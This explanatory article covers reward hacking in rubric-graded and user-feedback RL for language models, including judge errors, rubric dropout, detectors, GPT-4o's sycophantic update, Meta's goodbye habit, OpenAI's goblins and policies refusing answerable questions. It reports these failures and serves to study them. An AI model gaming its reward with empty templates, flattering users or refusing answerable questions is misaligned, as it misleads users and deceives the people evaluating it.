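This invented rubric is for grading answers to a user who asks what to do about a calf that has been sore and swollen since a long flight. It uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

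| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a blood clot is possible | 1.0 | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | 1.0 | No |
| Says to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness | 0.7 | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user to wait for the swelling to go down | 0.9 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Yes |
| **Total** | **3.9** | **2.9** |

The reward is 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, but the single rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

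The score can be wrong for two reasons. The judge might mark the third criterion as met when the answer only says to "watch for other symptoms". Or an answer could score 1 by meeting all five criteria, even if it also makes the false and dangerous claim that aspirin will dissolve the clot.

### What a judge costs

Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge has to read the rubric as well as the answer, and it usually writes its verdicts one token at a time. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) points out that developers can write each prompt's rubric once and store it. Every new answer still needs a verdict on every criterion.

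Scoring the 400,000 answers of 500 tokens each from the earlier example with an 8-billion-parameter reward model costs roughly $8, assuming an H100 runs at a third of its full speed and costs $3 an hour. If a judge reads 1,500 tokens for each answer, including the question and rubric, and writes 600, then at the token prices given in *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $230 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $5,400. This difference is one reason developers often train against weaker judges.

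Rubric judges aren't necessarily slower than other judges that write out their reasoning. *OpenRubrics* (2025) reports that a rubric writer and judge took 131 seconds on 100 prompts, while several reasoning reward models took 171 to 382 seconds. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a way to compress the judge's written reasoning into internal vectors.

A judge can also score answers without generating text. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion. Training against this classifier raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised the score to only 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. But the classifier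 can reproduce GPT-4o's mistakes, and it brings back something close to a learned reward model, with a score for each criterion.

### Over-optimising a rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) trained policies against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. In the medical run described earlier, gold reward peaked near step 240 and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The decline was steeper on the science task, where the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Late in that run, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit. Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a single template can earn credit on many prompts.

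The proposed remedy leaves a random part of each rubric out of the score at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades against the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging compute.

Hiding a fraction f of the criteria shrinks every answer's expected lead over its group by the same factor, 1 − f, and GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation. But hiding criteria adds the most noise to leads that depend on a single criterion. If half the criteria are hidden, an answer that leads by 1 point on one criterion keeps either the whole lead or none of it, while an answer whose 1-point lead is spread evenly over ten criteria usually keeps between 0.3 and 0.7 points. The team offers this as intuition for why a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more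 slowly, not as an established mechanism.

The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Task | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

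The method slows the decline but hardly changes the peak. On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it hidden. A developer who could check the gold score and stop at the peak would therefore gain little from it.

The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. A repeat of the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden scored 23.1, slightly below the full rubric's 23.2. The larger gains on science are more convincing.

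Randomly hiding criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises that to 50%. This change added between 0.8 and 2.8 points in the team's main comparisons. However, the largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, and an earlier pair of runs in that setting favoured hiding criteria separately.

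### Is the judge wrong, or the rubric?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) distinguished errors in applying a rubric from omissions in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then checked the answers.

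To measure judge error, the researchers had the three-member panel apply the training judge's rubrics to the same answers. They then calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

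In 36% of their mistakes, the judges accepted answers that met only part of a requirement. In 35% they gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% they accepted a related but different claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

To detect omissions, the panel compared answers from before and after training, both with and without the rubrics. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

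The study's results allow a rough estimate of each cause's overall share of the decline, though the study doesn't report one. Switching to the better judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. If the effects of the two causes add up, judge error accounts for at least 58% of the medical decline and 81% of the science decline. The remaining 42% and 19% include the better judge's errors as well as the rubrics' omissions.

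The omissions may occur because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. But this evidence is a correlation, and the judges that worked without rubrics were also language models, which may have their own biases.

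Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

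### Can anyone detect the hacking?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a testbed with known biases. The reward is an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The researchers can track the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

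They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on instruction following and on medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy usually found a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers early in training.

The researchers then tested whether detectors could tell from training logs when the hacking began, without seeing the separate scores. One detector was a language-model agent that compared answers from different stages and ran its own calculations. Another was a model that checked answers one at a time.

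| Planted bias | Task | Hacking began | Agent's estimate | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Format | Instructions | Step 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words | Medical | Step 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Blessings | Medical | Step 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Self-praise | Medical | Step 460 | 454 | Missed |

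The agent's advantage probably came from comparing early and late answers, because a single answer containing a blessing looks harmless. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Natural biases may also be harder to find than a single planted one.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in scoring the best answers matter most because training pushes the policy towards those answers. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The top tenth of answers then receives 63% of the trained policy's probability, and the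 bottom half receives less than 1%.

If the scores rank every answer correctly, the trained policy's answers beat 90% of the reference policy's on average. Reversing the ranking within the worst half leaves that figure at 90%, but reversing it within the best half cuts it to 60%. With a smaller β, the 60% falls towards 50%, which is no better than the reference policy. The result depends on the quality of the answers with the highest *scores*. Those answers are still fairly good in this example, but an empty template that satisfied every criterion would lower the figure further.

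A rubric can't rank two strong answers that both meet every criterion. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong answers and asked it to add criteria that separated them. For a patient with serious symptoms, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. On medical questions, refining the rubrics with four varied pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%, and its HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351.

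Over-optimisation still occurred with the refined rubrics, but later. Their accuracy at picking the better of two strong answers rose only from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as wrong. GPT-4.1 also chose the winners for the win rates, so the HealthBench gain is the stronger evidence.

### Can developers repair a rubric?

A developer may be able to correct a rubric by adding a line, while correcting a scalar reward model usually requires collecting new comparisons and retraining it. In the checklist experiments, some policies wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers gave every checklist an extra criterion requiring a direct answer.

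Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric until that answer loses marks. One original rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The revisions raised the rubrics' accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 tests.

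Wording criteria better doesn't help if the judge gives credit without applying them. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. They propose scoring whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, then using the lowest of the three scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training the judge, partly by checking the values it extracts from answers.

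Fan and Yoon also revised the rubrics during training in response to the policy's latest errors. This raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions from 8.8% to 13.0%. Retraining from the start with only the finished rubrics reached 9.0%. The comparison rests on single runs, but it suggests that a rubric repaired for one policy may not suit another, or even the same policy at an earlier stage. Rubric repair may therefore have to be ongoing, much like collecting new comparisons.

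The evidence that rubrics make a reward easier to repair is stronger than the evidence that they make it harder to hack. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify and count the criteria that the judge had misapplied, which is impossible with a single score. But the long training runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they don't show whether rubrics withstand more optimisation than learned reward models do. Developers who use rubrics still need evaluators, preferably people, to judge some answers without the rubric, because even an accurate judge will miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

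## How has the problem shown up in deployed assistants?

A reward can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may predict human judgements inaccurately, giving high scores to answers that the people who labelled its training data would reject. Or it may predict their judgements accurately, but the judgements measure the wrong thing. New labels can correct the first problem, but in the second case more labels of the same kind only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing.

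Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this, and training collapsed. Showing the new answers to the original labellers would probably have exposed the mistake, because few people want an apology in every answer. The same check might not have exposed the fault in the best-known incident, at OpenAI, because users liked the answers.

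### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). It began restoring the previous version the next day.

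OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others concerned memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The account gives no weights or scores, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible answer points out the flaw, and another praises the plan. The primary reward gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the total is the primary reward plus w times the thumbs reward, the frank answer leads by

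0.2 − 0.5w.

With w at 0.3, the frank answer still leads by 0.05. Suppose the other changes in the update halve its lead on the primary reward, from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Version | Frank answer's lead on primary reward | Weight on thumbs, w | Frank answer's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Thumbs reward only | 0.20 | 0.3 | +0.05 |
| Other changes only | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
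| Everything together | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Testing each change separately would find the frank answer ahead every time. Only the combination puts the flattering answer in front.

A small change in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.02, the ideal policy produces the frank answer 92% of the time when its reward is 0.05 higher than the other answer's, and 8% of the time when it is 0.05 lower. Real runs stop before reaching the ideal policy, but they move towards it.

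The balance also differs from prompt to prompt. On a mathematics question where the pleasing answer is wrong, the primary reward might favour the correct answer by 0.9, and a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.3 would not change which answer scores higher. The thumbs reward decides the outcome when the primary reward scores both answers almost equally, which is more likely with opinions, plans and personal disputes. A model could therefore become much more flattering without scoring lower on mathematics or coding tests.

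### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, which had also supplied part of the training reward. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good.

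Users' reactions to flattery help explain the result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who could not rate the answer.

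Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic, and that management approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user results than to testers' impressions.

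The problem was mainly that OpenAI measured the wrong thing. Users did approve of the answers, so a more accurate model of their approval would not have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if satisfaction means returning to the product, because flattery made people in the experiments more willing to return. OpenAI later addressed the problem more directly by committing to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

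### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published figures for a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts differed. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts. They compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts for each.

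| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness. The gain was also small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, because only about 0.1% of messages had received a heart before.

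Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of heart reactions. Most of the lost helpfulness therefore seems to have come from optimising for hearts rather than from predicting them badly.

The goodbyes look more like the result of misreading what users' hearts meant. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. But saying goodbye early doesn't make a user happier. The most heavily optimised version repeatedly said "bye" to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where the user expects one.

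### The goblins

OpenAI's second incident was less harmful but lasted longer. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language.

Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere. The prompt alone could have explained some of this, so OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the rewards of answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of answers that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature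 answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward indifferent to creatures would do so in about half. (The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.)

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although the Nerdy reward had never scored such responses. OpenAI found that as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The same weights produce every answer, so an update that makes a word more likely after one system prompt can make it more likely after others. For example, if mentions triple from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might also triple from 0.02% to 0.06% of other answers. There were 39 times as many responses without the personality as with it, so even a low rate would be noticeable.

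*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The rewarded behaviour spread to similar actions that earned no reward.

The habit also entered later training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused. A model fine-tuned on such answers starts reinforcement learning with the habit already in place. If that model also serves as the reference policy, a KL penalty does not discourage the habit, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from that model.

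OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

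The Nerdy reward was probably a misreading, since it was meant to encourage a style but favoured particular words. This case is less clear than the apologies, though, because a person judging a single answer for playfulness might also prefer one that mentions a goblin. The metaphor becomes tiresome only when it recurs, and a reward that scores each answer separately can't detect repetition across conversations. The metaphor's spread to other personalities is a separate problem, because it came from how the policy generalised and not from any score given to answers in those personalities.

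### DeepSeek's limit on preference rewards

DeepSeek dealt with the risk by using preference rewards only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The second lasted 1,700 steps and included general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 (24%). The developers limited these steps because, they say, training longer with such a reward may lead to reward hacking. As evidence, they show a run in which the score from their helpfulness reward model rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

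The developers had already taken some care with that reward model. They had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. For mathematics, coding and logic, they used no learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking and the cost of retraining.

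The developers attribute the decline to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. But a fall in programming performance could also be an alignment tax, which can occur even when the reward is accurate. Blind comparisons of answers to general requests would help distinguish these explanations.

The stage was short only compared with the rest of R1's training. If each step used 512 answers, as in the first stage, 400 steps produced about 205,000 answers, compared with 256,000 in InstructGPT's whole run. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide for other developers, whose reward models and batch sizes will differ. They can more easily copy the decision to put the preference reward last, which Amazon also did with Rufus-Air.

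### Noticing trouble without a gold reward

During a real run, developers watch several imperfect substitutes for the gold reward.

A *held-out reward model*, like the one in Anthropic's split-data test, can score the policy's answers throughout a run with little extra computation, but it misses any error it shares with the reward model used in training. A second model trained on thumbs ratings would presumably have given the flattering GPT-4o high scores too. Using judges from different companies may not solve this, because their mistakes are becoming more alike, according to research cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). In that paper, policies learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge gave low scores to answers of that kind. Policies trained with a jury of several judges learned the same bias. Questions with known answers can reveal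 this fault, but only on topics where such questions exist.

Testing on held-out prompts is a weaker check than testing with a held-out reward model. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the reward on unseen prompts rose along with the training reward, which suggests that the improvement wasn't confined to the training prompts. But the same judge scored both sets, so exploiting a flaw in the judge would raise both scores. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure the judge's agreement with people or with other judges.

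*Blind human comparison* is the closest substitute for gold reward. People choose the better of two answers, one from an earlier version and one from a later version, without knowing which is which. This would catch padding, needless apologies and empty templates, but people may prefer flattery, as they did in the A/B test. It also tends to miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one answer in 1,000, a set of 500 answers from the new version has a 61% chance of containing no example. Repeated quirks are hard to catch too, because someone who sees a goblin mentioned in only one answer has no reason to object. Asking experts to use the model for longer, as OpenAI's testers did, can reveal patterns that single comparisons miss, but managers may find it easy to overrule the experts' impressions.

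Answer length is easy to track and reveals one of the most common faults. Tracking it would not have revealed the fault in Meta's model, because the most heavily optimised version's answers were only 2% shorter than the baseline's, while its use of "bye" nearly quadrupled. Meta's team had checked beforehand that its reward model's scores depended little on length. DeepSeek had also controlled for length and still saw signs of reward hacking.

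*KL divergence* helps to find broken runs. Lambert notes that researchers follow it closely, and that a very large value can indicate a bug. Small, specific habits hardly affect it. Raising the share of answers that contain "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a divergence of only

0.028 ln(0.028/0.0072) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.9928) ≈ 0.017 nats.

Whole runs can use tens of nats, so this would be invisible. A large divergence, on the other hand, can be harmless.

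*Searching rollouts* looks for features that become more common during training or that appear unusually often in high-scoring answers. OpenAI's goblin audit did both. Unless the answers compared are to the same prompt, a word may seem to earn high rewards only because it belongs to an easy topic. A word count works only if someone knows which word to count. OpenAI's first check included "goblin" because a safety researcher had come across a few goblins and asked for the word to be included. Flattery is harder to find this way because it has no single characteristic word.

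Automated searches can cover more. *SearchArt* (2026) describes training an agent to search for information. Its auditing system revises its own checks as the policy changes, because a fixed list of rules can't anticipate every kind of hacking. Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, often recognisable concepts. They passed records of Diplomacy games through a separate model, looked for features whose frequency changed during the player's training, and had a language model group related ones. One group tracked the player's growing habit of posing as Napoleon.

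Such searches produce many false leads. The autoencoder had about 262,000 features, so testing them all at the usual 5% threshold could produce some 13,000 apparent trends by chance. The team checked which findings were informative by testing whether a description of each one helped a language model tell early game excerpts from late ones. The descriptions helped for 26 of 29 feature groups, but for only 3 of 14 trends that another language model had proposed from summaries of the games. Yet three developers of the training environment had rated the summary-based trends slightly more helpful than the feature groups, so a convincing description is weak evidence of a real change.

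A developer who finds a real change must still judge whether it matters. In November 2025, OpenAI measured the 175% rise in mentions of goblins, but it didn't look especially alarming at the time. The company removed the reward responsible only after launching GPT-5.4 the following year.
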